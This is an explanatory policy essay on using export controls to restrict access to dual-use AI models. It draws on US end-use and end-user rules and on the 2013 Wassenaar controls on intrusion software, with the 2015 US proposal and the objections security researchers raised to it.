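# Restricting access to dual-use AI models by end use or by end user: the precedent of intrusion software

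## How export controls sort technology by item, use and recipient

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge out of the country. They grew out of attempts to limit the spread of weapons, but governments now also apply them to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, or both protective and harmful ones. An AI model that finds flaws in computer code is dual-use in the second sense, because a bank can use it to repair its systems and a thief can use it to break into them.

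A government that wants to let a bank have a product but keep it from a thief can write an end-use control, which restricts the product according to what the recipient intends to do with it, or an end-user control, which restricts it according to who the recipient is. AI companies can set similar rules for their own customers.

The closest precedent is a set of export controls on hacking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states that agree on common export control lists and then put them into their own laws. In 2013 it extended those lists to products for making and running intrusion software, which is broadly software that gets past a device's protections to take data or alter how programs run. Security researchers objected in 2015 that the US version would cover their defensive work, and the states revised the controls in 2017. This history is relevant to which legitimate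 users a similar rule for AI would restrict and which dangerous users it would fail to stop.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs dual-use controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) divides them into list-based controls, which apply to products that BIS has described in advance, and catch-all controls, which can apply to an American product that is not on any list.

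### Three triggers for a license

A vulnerability scanner is a program that searches a network for weak points. Defenders run it so they can fix what it finds, and attackers can run it too. Suppose an American firm sells a scanner with built-in encryption to customers abroad.

The firm begins with item control, a license requirement that depends on what the product is. BIS's Commerce Control List has ten categories, from nuclear materials to spacecraft, and gives each entry a classification number and a technical description. One paragraph of BIS's *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* covers encryption software that maps a network or inspects its traffic and adapts in real time to what it finds, a description that fits the more advanced scanners. The firm sends BIS the technical details and waits thirty days. If BIS doesn't object, the firm may sell to any end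 user, private or governmental, outside the embargoed countries, and it reports most of those sales twice a year.

If the firm then adds a module that can break into the networks the product scans or knock them offline, the product becomes a network penetration tool under the same section, and the firm needs an individual license to sell it to a government body outside a list of favored countries. The new feature moves the product into a stricter class even if the customer's plans have not changed. But the stricter rule also depends on whether the buyer is a government, so an item control can include a recipient test.

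End-use controls depend much less on an item's features. Under BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, an exporter needs a license to send any item subject to the EAR, listed or not, if the exporter knows that the item is for a "military-intelligence end use" in China, Russia or several other countries. The term covers work such as developing, operating or repairing military equipment that supports the intelligence arm of an armed service. The rule would apply if a contractor in Shanghai wanted the scanner for work on such equipment, but not if a hotel chain in the same city bought an identical copy. BIS would review an application to supply the contractor with a presumption of denial, and the thirty-day route would not help. BIS's *§ 744.1 General provisions* lists comparable rules for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work, and for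 some supercomputers and chip-making.

End-user controls depend instead on who the recipient is. Half of § 744.22 works this way. A firm that knowingly sells its scanner to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence directorate, needs a license wherever the GRU's office is and whatever the GRU wants the scanner for. That section covers a type of body, while the Entity List covers named foreign parties. A committee of officials can add a party under BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Those interests include the protection of human rights. If the scanner's buyer is on the list, the firm needs a license for the items specified in the buyer's entry, which can be everything subject to the EAR, even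 if the buyer only wants to protect its payroll system.

BIS can also require a license for a particular export without publishing anything, by sending one company an is-informed letter. The requirement takes effect immediately. If the goods are already on their way, the company must stop the shipment until it has the license.

### What the exporter has to know

An end-use rule depends on another organization's plans, which the seller usually cannot observe. BIS's *Part 772*, the glossary of the EAR, addresses this by defining knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness from a seller's conscious disregard or deliberate avoidance of facts. So the scanner firm can be liable even if it never hears a customer admit to anything, but a vague unease does not amount to knowledge.

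BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed a stricter test for knowledge, which would have replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not" and added a reasonable-person standard. The definition in force in August 2026 still uses "high probability." The difference matters most when a seller has doubts about a customer. A seller who puts the chance of a forbidden use at 55 percent would have had knowledge under the proposal but probably does not under the current text, since few people would call 55 percent a high probability.

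Even without knowledge, a firm may see warning signs, which the regulations call red flags. BIS explains how to handle them in its "Know Your Customer" guidance. A firm that sees no red flags may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to verify it, unless a specific rule requires more. Once a flag appears, the firm must ask about the end use, the end user and the destination, and judge whether the answers explain the flag. If they do not, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS. Staying ignorant on purpose does not help the firm. If managers tell the sales force to keep customers from discussing their plans, for example, BIS calls this self-blinding and usually treats it as an aggravating factor.

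BIS's examples include a customer who is reluctant to say what a product is for, a freight forwarder named as the final destination, and a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Many of the others, such as an abnormal shipping route or packaging that does not match the destination, come from physical trade and are of little use to a firm that sells downloads. Some are useful to such a firm, including a new customer that shares managers with a company on the Entity List and a new customer that wants a product the seller had adapted for a company now on that list.

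These rules leave room for a buyer to lie convincingly. A buyer with a respectable website and a plausible account of its security-testing business may raise no red flags, and the seller may then rely on that account.

### Licenses, exceptions and deemed exports

A license is BIS's authorization for an export or other regulated activity. The seller applies, names the parties and the use, and waits for officials to decide. A license exception is a standing permission written into the regulations, such as License Exception ENC, which provides the thirty-day route for the scanner. The exporter decides whether the sale meets the exception's conditions and, if it does, ships without an individual license. Exceptions spare ordinary sellers much delay, but they also shift the judgment about the customer from the government to a company that wants to make the sale. This is one reason exporters generally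 cannot use them when dealing with a party on the Entity List.

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a deemed export, even if nothing crosses a border. US citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain protected people do not count as foreign persons. The deemed export rule covers source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. BIS treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

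If the scanner firm employs an Iranian engineer in Texas on a temporary visa, showing her the controlled source code is an export to Iran, even though the code stays in Texas. Giving her the finished program to run does not count as an export. If she later becomes a Canadian citizen, showing her the source code is an export to Canada, and if she gets a green card, it is not an export. Under License Exception ENC, the firm needs no license for most foreign employees to work on its own products, but the exception does not cover nationals of embargoed countries. The deemed export rule is therefore an end-user control based on nationality, which is at best a rough guide to what an engineer will do with the code.

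### Over-capture and evasion

Over-capture occurs when a rule restricts people or activities it was not meant to stop. Evasion occurs when people the rule was meant to stop gain access anyway, through false statements, intermediaries, new companies or substitute products. Cremean notes that overzealous controls can cost American firms foreign revenue, disrupt supply chains and damage relations with allies, while inadequate ones raise the risk that weapons technology spreads.

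Tightening the rule to reduce evasion can also block more honest customers, because the seller sees only imperfect signs of a customer's purpose, and honest customers show many of the same signs as dishonest ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the 1,000 firms that ask for the scanner want it for break-ins. A check that flags 8 of those 10 and 5 percent of the other 990 holds up about 50 honest firms. A stricter check that flags all 10 and 20 percent of the honest firms stops two more dangerous buyers but holds up roughly 150 more legitimate ones. Whether the stricter check is worthwhile depends on how much damage two buyers can do, which may differ between a scanner and a missile part.

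Dishonest buyers can respond to extra questions by rewriting their answers or setting up a new company, so the burden of those questions falls mostly on honest firms. Loosening the rule with an exception for security researchers helps researchers, but it also gives everyone else a reason to claim to be a researcher.

A company on the Entity List can register a new name at the same office and order again. BIS can therefore list an address by itself, when several listed parties share it or when BIS does not know the name of the company there. The license requirement then covers every company that uses the address, even if it has no other connection to a listed party. BIS may remove the address if, for example, someone there starts to screen clients effectively.

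Better information can reduce both errors at once, and BIS gathers some by sending officials to check how foreign recipients use what they bought. But these inspections take time and need the host government's cooperation. A rule that is easy for sellers to apply usually relies on a proxy for intent, such as nationality, address or type of organization, and then reducing one error increases the other.

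### Weights, hosted access and outputs

With a scanner, what the firm sells is fairly clear, but a government or company that wants to limit access to an AI model has to decide which of several things to restrict.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the file containing them can run a copy of the model on suitable computers. Sending weights abroad is the closest AI equivalent of shipping a product, because the recipient keeps what was sent. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that anyone who holds the weights can also run the model without the developer's restrictions or modify it for malicious purposes. The developer must therefore rely on the buyer to keep to any conditions of use attached to the sale, and has few ways to check.

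Under hosted access, the model stays on the provider's servers. The user sends a request through an app or a programming interface and gets an answer, which looks more like buying a service. BIS has drawn this line for ordinary software, explaining in its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) that the EAR control commodities, software and technology but not services. BIS says that a security professional who runs a penetration-testing program for a foreign client from a server in the United States has exported nothing, but that putting the program on the client's network first could require a license.

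The reasoning goes back to an inquiry about cloud computing that BIS answered in January 2009. A company had asked whether providers of rented computing power were exporters, and whether they had to ask about a customer's nationality. In a later opinion, BIS restated its main conclusion that the service falls outside the EAR because the provider does not ship or transmit any controlled commodity, software or technology to the user. BIS applied the same logic to staff, so a cloud provider needs no deemed export license for foreign administrators who maintain its systems, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) reported.

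The law can still restrict some services. The cloud opinions gave only BIS's position, and the Treasury Department could still bar a provider from serving sanctioned people or countries. The EAR also prohibit Americans from certain activities in support of weapons programs and foreign military intelligence. And lawyers dispute whether the cloud opinions settle the question for AI, because a customer who rents computing power brings its own software and data, while the user of a hosted model relies on what the provider built.

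Outputs are the answers a model returns, such as a paragraph or a piece of code. Restricting outputs means blocking some answers while leaving the rest of the service open. Although an output is delivered through a service, it can resemble a product, because the user can keep a technical document. Just Security argues that existing law already covers such a document if it contains controlled technology, because the legal definitions depend on the content of the information, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it. On this view, the exporter is the company that runs the model and gives the user access. Public material is generally exempt, but a model can combine public facts into something that no one has published.

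If that argument is right, the provider would have to assess the item, use and recipient for every answer. It would have to classify the text, which can take a human expert hours, and know who is asking. In Just Security's example, the same transfer needs no license for a Canadian in Canada, may be a deemed export for a South African in the United States, and may be illegal for a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about their identity and location, or disguise a forbidden request as a harmless one. The provider could refuse whole subjects instead, but the lists cover so much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and other fields that this would also block legitimate research, teaching and commercial work.

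## The 2013 Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

During the 2011 uprisings across the Middle East and North Africa, journalists and campaign groups began to trace the equipment governments used to watch protesters. Much of it came from Europe. Evidence emerged that a French company had supplied Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya with a system for monitoring internet traffic. *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), by the campaign group Privacy International, reports that the spyware FinFisher was allegedly used in Bahrain on some 77 computers, including those of prominent human rights lawyers, activists and politicians. FinFisher came from Gamma, a company based in the United Kingdom and Germany. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) described how Ethiopia's government used Gamma's technology against a citizen in Maryland. This was discovered by Citizen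 Lab, a research center at the University of Toronto, not by the US government.

In *Human rights, the European Union and dual-use export controls*, Mark Bromley found that most of the systems sold fell outside states' export controls, although some of the security forces that received them had used them in connection with torture and arbitrary arrest. The British government reportedly controlled one Gamma product in 2012, but only because it used encryption.

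Critics singled out France and the UK, and each government proposed a new entry for the Wassenaar lists. The French proposal covered systems that analyze traffic across a national network. The British one covered what its drafters called "Advanced Persistent Threat Software and related equipment (offensive cyber tools)", according to Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology*. The member states adopted both in December 2013. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) lists three new entries for intrusion software (4.A.5, 4.D.4 and 4.E.1.c) and a new definition.

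Concern for human rights had driven the campaign, but the states gave security as their reason, saying that the tools "may be detrimental to international and regional security and stability". Bromley points out that Wassenaar has no clear mandate to address human rights through its dual-use list, and that its guidelines for licensing dual-use goods do not mention human rights.

### What counts as intrusion software

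The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 1382/2014* (2014) put the definition into EU law. A program has to meet two conditions. The first is that it must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by "monitoring tools", such as antivirus products, firewalls and intrusion detection systems, or to defeat the "protective countermeasures" of a computer or other network-capable device, such as a phone or a smart meter. Protective countermeasures are techniques for ensuring that code runs safely. The regulation's examples are data execution prevention, which stops a computer from running instructions out of memory meant for data; address space layout randomization, which shuffles a program's parts in memory so that an attacker cannot predict where they are; and sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the device.

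The other condition is that the program must extract or change data on the device, or modify "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that instructions from outside can run. For example, an attacker can craft a file that makes a document reader run the attacker's commands instead of displaying the file. A backup program extracts data but does not qualify as intrusion software, because it neither hides from antivirus software nor defeats a protection.

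Notes to the definition exclude hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one machine; debuggers, which let a programmer pause another program and inspect it; and reverse engineering tools, which help people work out how finished software functions. They also exclude digital rights management software, and tracking or recovery software that manufacturers, administrators or users are meant to install.

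### Controlling the tools around it

The drafters defined intrusion software but did not put it on the control list. John King, a British export control official, later explained in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017) that each instance of intrusion software is different and that every infected device would be a potential export violation. Someone who flew abroad with a compromised laptop could have needed a license to carry it. Officials and experts who had worked on the text also told Privacy International that a direct control would have made it harder for researchers and antivirus companies to share malware samples (*Export controls and the implications for security research tools*).

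The drafters controlled products and knowledge related to intrusion software. Entry 4.A.5 covers systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. Entry 4.D.4 covers software specially designed or modified for the same purposes.

Entry 4.E.1.c covers "technology" for the "development" of intrusion software. Technology means knowledge, such as technical data or assistance, and development means everything before serial production, from design research to prototype testing. This entry departs from the drafters' scheme because it controls technology for the intrusion software itself. Under these entries, an exporter doesn't need a license to send the finished program abroad but may need one to send the know-how for writing it.

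General entries in the same part of the list also cover software for making the controlled products, and technology for developing, producing or using them. In *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, the main published defense of the controls, the security researcher Collin Anderson treats user training and after-sales support as uncontrolled because 4.E.1.c covers only development. That conclusion seems hasty, since training a customer to run a controlled server could count as technology for the server's use, unless it is the minimum needed to operate a server that officials have already licensed.

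Two general notes exempt some of what the entries cover. Software is exempt if it is in the public domain, meaning that anyone may pass it on, or if shops sell it from stock without restriction and buyers can install it without much help. Technology is exempt if it is in the public domain or is "basic scientific research", which excludes work aimed mainly at a practical goal. The research exemption does not cover software, so a scientist's unpublished program does not qualify for it.

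### A product test for a problem about people

The three entries are item controls and mention no forbidden use or user. Yet the UK's Export Control Organisation, which ran British export licensing, said that governments had introduced them partly out of concern about the use of such tools to breach human rights, as iTnews reported in *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls*. The entries also don't distinguish between breaking into a device with the owner's permission and without it. A bank that hires testers to attack its own network and a secret police force that attacks a lawyer's phone can both need a program that evades antivirus software and runs outside commands. The exclusion for tracking software comes closest to recognizing consent, because it depends on who is meant to install the program.

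The words "specially designed" narrow the entries, but only by what the maker designed the product to do. British officials classify a product by its original design purpose, even if a buyer has another purpose for it. Officials consider the customer only when deciding whether to grant a license, and by then an honest exporter has already had to apply and wait. EU law requires them to take account of all relevant considerations in that decision, including the risk of internal repression.

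The French entry shows that a technical description can more closely match the use it is meant to restrict. It applies only to a system that works on a national-scale network, searches by personal details such as a name or phone number, and maps a person's relationships. Few products other than surveillance systems do all of that, and BIS expected the entry to cover only five or six products. Intrusion software has no such distinguishing function, because attackers and testers use the same methods.

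The exemption for widely sold software creates another mismatch. BlackShades, a $40 spyware program, was sold openly, so Anderson puts it outside the controls, although attackers linked to governments had used it against dissidents. FinFisher charged at least €1,170 for each target device and sold only to governments, so its systems got no exemption. That suited the drafters, who wanted to control professional suppliers. But a company that sells a testing tool only to customers it has vetted is no longer selling "without restriction", so vetting can lose it the exemption.

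### Four examples

FinFisher and its Italian competitor Hacking Team each sold spyware that ran secretly on a target's device, along with a control server that collected the data. The program on the device is intrusion software, so the entries do not cover it. The server exists to communicate with that program, so it falls under 4.D.4 if the company supplies it as software and under 4.A.5 if the company ships a machine. The drafting works best here, because the customer can do little with the spyware alone. Anderson also expected some protection against evasion, because these systems need constant updates and support, so a vendor can notice when a customer's needs or the system's place in a network change.

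A penetration-testing framework, which security staff use to attack their own or a client's network and find out whether the defenses hold, is a harder case. Metasploit, for example, contains exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw, and delivers them to the target. Some exploits defeat protective countermeasures and run instructions supplied from outside, so a framework designed to deliver them falls under 4.D.4. Metasploit's open-source version is exempt because it is in the public domain, but a commercial framework sold only to selected customers is not. King's slides make the same distinction, listing penetration-testing software as controlled and open-source versions as uncontrolled. Two programs with identical functions can therefore be treated differently for reasons unrelated to who will be attacked.

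An exploit generator finds a flaw in a program and automatically writes code that exploits it. Researchers use such generators to learn which flaws are dangerous enough to fix first. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, argued that the entries cover these tools. Generated code that defeats a protection and redirects the target program is intrusion software, and the generator falls under 4.D.4 because its purpose is to produce such code. A researcher could email the exploit to a colleague in another country without a license, but would need one to send the generator unless she had published it.

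Anderson would answer that an exploit alone is not intrusion software, only a component of some spyware products. On this reading, a tool that generates exploits does not generate intrusion software. That would protect researchers, but it is hard to reconcile with the definition, which an exploit can meet on its own. Anderson himself urged officials not to adopt broader interpretations, which suggests that the wording alone would not rule them out.

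The last example is a technical explanation of a new flaw, which a researcher sends privately to the software's maker abroad. If the researcher explains only where the flaw is and how to trigger a crash, the report gives little help in developing intrusion software and should not be controlled. A fuller report may explain how to get past the device's protections and run commands, because the maker needs to know how serious the flaw is. On a literal reading, that explanation is controlled technology under 4.E.1.c. The exemptions for public information and basic research do not cover it, because it is not yet public and its aim is too practical to count as basic research.

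British officials nevertheless told Privacy International that reporting a vulnerability needs no license, and King's slides list "bug bounty reports", for which companies pay researchers, as uncontrolled. The Export Control Organisation's 2015 guidance was stricter. According to iTnews, an explanation of how to run outside instructions would probably be exempt only if the sole outcome it described was launching a calculator, which researchers often do as a harmless demonstration. Tom Cross, the chief technology officer of a security startup, objected that a technique that can open a calculator can run any other program. A simple report therefore needs no license, but a full one may need one, even though it is more useful to the company that has to fix the flaw.

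### Early use in Europe

The EU's version took effect around the start of 2015. It bound every member state directly, but national officials interpreted the entries and decided on licenses. Hacking Team said it was complying, and German authorities confirmed that companies had asked for licenses to export spyware. Bromley found that practice varied between states and that most companies appeared to accept the rules. Gamma, however, reportedly moved its intrusion software work to offices in countries outside Wassenaar. This is an early but ambiguous sign of evasion, because a report of a move does not show what the company then sold or to whom.

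Defenders of the text in these months listed many things it did not control. British officials told Privacy International that they did not control research on vulnerabilities, zero-day exploits (which use flaws the software's maker does not yet know about), software for unlocking iPhones, or fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it fails. A product was not controlled merely because it was useful for an intrusion. The digital rights group EFF (2015) also said the British version did not control exploits or vulnerability reporting, though it thought the Wassenaar definition itself could cover legitimate tools.

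Vupen, a French company that sold exploits to governments, disagreed with that reading and maintained that the new rules covered all exploits. Privacy International wrote to the company several times to ask why and got no explanation. The group had itself warned in December 2013 that the definition was too broad. It grew more confident only after talking to the drafters, so its reassurance rested largely on what officials said they intended. Even in 2015, it conceded that exploits for products like FinFisher "might fall under" 4.E.1.c.

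A researcher without a lawyer had little way to judge such assurances. In July 2015, iTnews reported, a researcher in Britain withheld details of exploits from an academic paper for fear of breaking the rules. The Export Control Organisation published its guidance later that summer, and the University of Cambridge (2015) referred its staff to it in September. The organisation stated that the government did not want to inhibit security research, but its guidance was not legally binding, and it told exporters to take their own legal advice. Exporters who needed a license could expect a decision within 20 days in most cases and within 60 days in nearly all. Cross thought that was far too slow when new zero-day vulnerabilities were appearing every week.

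## The 2015 US proposal and the security researchers' objections

The United States took longer than the EU to apply the 2013 controls because officials were unsure which products the entries on intrusion software covered. On May 20, 2015, BIS published a draft rule in the Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), and accepted public comments until July 20. Officials told Privacy International that their first review had found only a handful of technologies that the entries would cover. But BIS acknowledged in the draft that it did not know how the rule would affect businesses. It asked companies how many more license applications they would have to file, and whether the rule would interfere with their research or their ability to protect their networks.

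### What BIS proposed

BIS used the Wassenaar definition and entries and called the products "cybersecurity items." An exporter would need a license to send one to any country except Canada. Almost none of the license exceptions would apply, apart from one for exports to or for the US government. The law firm Akin Gump noted in *BIS Proposes Broad New Licensing Requirements for Exports Involving Cybersecurity Technology* that BIS would have to approve nearly every transaction in advance. A company that had been selling a penetration-testing product under License Exception ENC could no longer use that exception. BIS also withheld the exception it normally uses to apply Wassenaar's exemption for widely sold software. Published software and technology stayed outside the EAR.

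The buyer's identity mattered only once an application reached BIS. Officials would favor sales to American companies and their subsidiaries outside the countries of most concern, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They would also favor sales to "foreign commercial partners" in certain friendly countries, meaning private firms that had a contract with the American company and a business need to share its proprietary information. They would judge other applications case by case, considering human rights among other factors.

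As an exception, BIS would presume denial of license applications for any item that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities." BIS defined neither term. In common usage, a rootkit is software that alters a computer's operating system so that it can hide there and keep control, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker has had zero days to fix. Applicants would have to explain how their product kept such functions out, and BIS could ask for the source code behind any controlled feature. It estimated that a license application would take 58 minutes to fill in.

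Security researchers were alarmed, and in June BIS published answers to 32 frequently asked questions (the FAQ). BIS said it would control the tools for creating and delivering exploits and malware, and the know-how for developing them, but not the exploits and malware themselves. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College who had criticized the Wassenaar text in 2014, quoted many of the answers in his formal comment and disputed them one by one (Bratus, 2015).

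### Tools that defenders need

The companies' most basic complaint was that attackers and defenders use the same techniques. Cheri McGuire of the antivirus company Symantec objected that BIS had assumed that tools for generating or delivering intrusion software were all for "nefarious purposes," when virtually every legitimate security company used them. The Christian Science Monitor's *The security industry files formal objections to Wassenaar proposal* excerpted her comment, along with one from Dave Aitel, whose company Immunity sold penetration-testing tools. Aitel argued that a firm can't tell whether its intrusion detection system works until someone attacks it, which is why security standards for payment cards and health data require penetration tests.

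BIS had already conceded that the rule would control some penetration-testing products. In the FAQ, it wrote that it knew of no other defensive products the rule would cover, and asked for examples. Bratus supplied several. A malware sandbox is a sealed environment in which analysts run a captured virus to see what it does. The sandbox has to exchange data with the virus, so its makers have arguably "specially designed" it to communicate with intrusion software. Most antivirus engines contain one. Training courses and hacking competitions use deliberately flawed programs for students to attack, and the organizers' software has to receive and run those attacks. When the maker of an old industrial control system stops supporting it, another company may write the updates. These have to get past the program's protections and change how it runs, so they can meet the definition of intrusion software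 themselves.

One of the weaker examples is a program that Cisco released to recover files locked by the TeslaCrypt ransomware. Bratus considered the program a classic exploit, but the Wassenaar definition concerns software that evades monitoring tools or defeats techniques for running code safely, and a criminal's encryption is neither a monitoring tool nor such a technique. The sandbox is a stronger example. BIS correctly answered that antivirus software falls outside the definition of intrusion software, but the rule also covered software designed to communicate with intrusion software, and it did not exempt programs that do so to study it.

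Privacy International, which supported the controls, argued in its comment that the words "specially designed" would leave some research tools uncontrolled. It also acknowledged that small companies with no experience of export law might not be able to tell whether a tool was controlled, and might give up on one that needed no license.

This objection was to the Wassenaar text. Bratus himself pointed out that BIS had only copied the phrase about communicating with intrusion software from it. *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation on the Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) likewise traced the language about a program's "standard execution path" to Wassenaar and urged BIS to get it changed there.

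### The same code, shown or sold

A proof of concept is code that a researcher writes to show that a flaw is real, usually by making the target program do something harmless. Randy Wheeler, the BIS official in charge of information technology controls, said on a conference call that vulnerability research was not controlled, but software used to help develop zero-day exploits for sale would be. EFF replied that "the existence of a price tag" is the only difference between an academic proof of concept and a zero-day for sale, and that researchers use the same software for both.

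In early July 2015, while the comment period was open, internal documents from the spyware company Hacking Team leaked online, including its correspondence with two exploit sellers, Vupen and Netragard. Collin Anderson, who had defended the Wassenaar controls, studied the emails with EFF, Human Rights Watch and three other groups for their joint *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce on Implementation of 2013 Wassenaar* (2015). They found that the information the sellers gave Hacking Team about a flaw did not differ substantially from an ordinary report of a critical vulnerability. Someone with a working proof of concept can replace its harmless payload with a harmful one. The groups concluded that the contract and the buyer distinguish a dangerous sale from a responsible disclosure, and that the technical data transferred usually do not.

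BIS tried to draw a technical line. It proposed to allow the export of exploits, including zero-days, but to control information for making a "controllable exploit that can reliably and predictably defeat protective countermeasures." It also wrote that a program that merely leaves evidence of a successful break-in is not intrusion software. Bratus called this self-contradictory, because an exploit can leave that evidence only by making the target run outside instructions, which is one of the behaviors the definition covers. His argument was stronger, since the definition depends on whether outside instructions can run, not on what they do.

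Reliability is also a poor way to identify attackers, because defenders need to know about it too. When researchers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, nobody was sure whether an attacker could use it to steal a server's private encryption keys. The internet company Cloudflare set an open challenge, and researchers and companies collaborated on more reliable exploits. This work would have been exempt because it was public, but Anderson and the groups noted that similar work often stays private. They also doubted that controlling know-how, while leaving exploits uncontrolled as BIS proposed, would stop spyware companies. A buyer who already has an exploit can usually work out the technique from the code. The control could therefore burden researchers who explain their findings while doing little to hinder the customers of exploit sellers.

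### Reporting a flaw across a border

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in software made in Germany. According to the FAQ, she could send the German company her exploit code without a license, even if neither of them meant to publish it. But she might need a license to send an explanation of how to develop such an exploit, unless she expected the information to become public.

Tom Cross of Drawbridge Networks answered that such detailed information often never becomes public, and that publishing it too early helps criminals. Bratus said that if a researcher sent only the code, the software company would have to rediscover what she already knew, and might issue a patch that stopped her sample but left the underlying weakness in place. He cited flaws that companies had first rated as minor but had to rate as critical after several exchanges with the researcher. Operators of industrial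 control systems may be unable to repair a flaw quickly, so they have good reason to keep its details secret. Yet the draft favored disclosures that were going to become public over ones that would stay private.

BIS officials had told Privacy International that nobody would need a license to report a vulnerability, but by July the group was less sure. In its comment, it maintained that the control was narrow because it covered only technology "peculiarly responsible" for an exploit's ability to do what the definition describes. But it accepted that someone who drew up a plan for such an exploit and sent it to a foreign company would need a license, and that this would mostly affect independent researchers and private firms. It also said that answers in an FAQ or over the telephone were not authoritative enough to rely on. Martin and Willis (2015), an export lawyer and a member of the Chrome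 security team at Google, doubted one of those answers. BIS had written that it would not control information about a vulnerability and its causes, but they believed that sometimes it could.

European researchers faced the same difficulty, because it came from Wassenaar's entry on technology for developing intrusion software. BIS made it worse by writing in the introduction to its draft that this technology "includes proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers," a statement Wassenaar had not adopted.

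### Restrictions that only BIS had proposed

The US proposal included a presumption of denial for rootkits and zero-days that was not in the Wassenaar text. Bratus objected that both words were jargon whose meaning depended on context. A "zero-day" could be a flaw unknown to the software's maker, unknown to a particular target, or new to the scientific literature. Under the last meaning, every finding worth publishing would be a zero-day. Antivirus products had used rootkit techniques to monitor the systems they protected. SELinux, security software from the US National Security Agency, is based on a Linux framework that supports the same kind of intervention.

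BIS replied that such functions were "more likely to be found in offensive systems." It would presume that a product was offensive if it contained a rootkit or a zero-day exploit or was specially programmed to deliver one, and it expected few or no applications for such products. But penetration-testing frameworks accept add-on modules. Anderson and the groups pointed out that researchers often disclose a new flaw by releasing a module, and that exploit sellers package their exploits the same way. The maker of a framework therefore cannot easily keep zero-days out of it, whatever its customers intend.

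BIS withheld the exemption for widely sold software because it believed that most of the products contained encryption and could not use that exemption anyway. The joint comment objected that some suites for developing exploits contain no encryption. American sellers would lose the exemption while European sellers kept it. The loss was serious for penetration testers. British officials had told Privacy International that almost all software for these testers was either open source or commercially available without restriction, and the officials were relying on the general exemptions to protect it. Privacy International called the American omission "extremely problematic" and asked BIS to reverse it.

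BIS would also apply its deemed export rule to the new items, and it confirmed in the FAQ that it planned no exception, even for transfers within one company. Representative James Langevin and three other members of Congress objected that no EU country had applied such a rule to intrusion software. They added that researchers often report flaws to a shared email address and cannot know who will read the message, let alone that person's nationality.

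Universities had a further problem. Bratus had been able to study the security of "smart grid" electrical equipment only because his group signed nondisclosure agreements with the manufacturers. Because the agreements kept the details private, the exemption for published research did not cover those details, and many of his graduate students were foreign. Speakers at security conferences, who often teach paid courses to small groups, also tend not to release their course materials, so they would have had to check the nationality of everyone in the room.

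BIS offered favorable review for many companies and broad licenses that would cover many transfers at once, but both still required an application. Privacy International, which had defended the draft on other points, agreed with the critics that the deemed export rules would "further amplify the negative consequences."

### How many licenses, and how long

Martin and Willis, writing for Google, said the company would have to request "thousands - maybe even tens of thousands" of licenses, because the rule could cover emails, code reviews, bug reports, instant messages and some in-person conversations. At BIS's estimate of 58 minutes each, 10,000 applications would take about 9,700 hours, roughly a year's work for five people. Martin and Willis published no breakdown of their figure, and it would fall sharply if BIS let one broad license cover a whole team or project. BIS said it expected to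 issue such licenses, but it had not written them into the draft.

The wait for a license may have been the greater burden. Bratus quoted an example from Iván Arce, a co-founder of the penetration-testing company Core Security, in which an American corporation owns a copy of Canvas, Immunity's testing product. A flaw has just become public, and the security administrator at a foreign subsidiary wants to find out which of her 3,000 devices an attacker could use it to break into. Headquarters would need a license to send her Canvas. Arce thought getting one could take from days to several weeks, and attackers would be using the flaw in the meantime. Headquarters could instead run the test from the United States, but it would probably have to lower some of its defenses to let the traffic through, and it might still need a license.

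A coalition of business groups complained that the rule would restrict honest companies while "malicious actors simply disregard compliance," in a letter quoted in the National Foreign Trade Council's *Organizations express concern proposed cyber export regulations could harm not improve U.S. cybersecurity*. That description fits criminals much better than the companies the controls targeted, which had offices, distributors and government contracts. The leaked documents indicated that Hacking Team believed it now needed individual licenses to sell outside the Wassenaar states. Privacy International counted Hacking Team customers in about 45 countries, including Ethiopia, Sudan and Uzbekistan, and noted that the company had faced no export restrictions before the new controls.

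Wassenaar required governments to license these products, but much of the predicted volume of license applications came from BIS's decisions to withdraw license exceptions and apply the deemed export rule. The same product could therefore need far more paperwork in the United States than in Europe.

### Effects on research

The American rule never took effect, so the figures from Google and the warnings from other companies remained untested predictions, made by firms that would have borne the costs. Lemos (2015) reported in *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research* that Mark Kuhr of Synack, a security company that worked with researchers in 35 countries, said the deemed export rules would make its business untenable.

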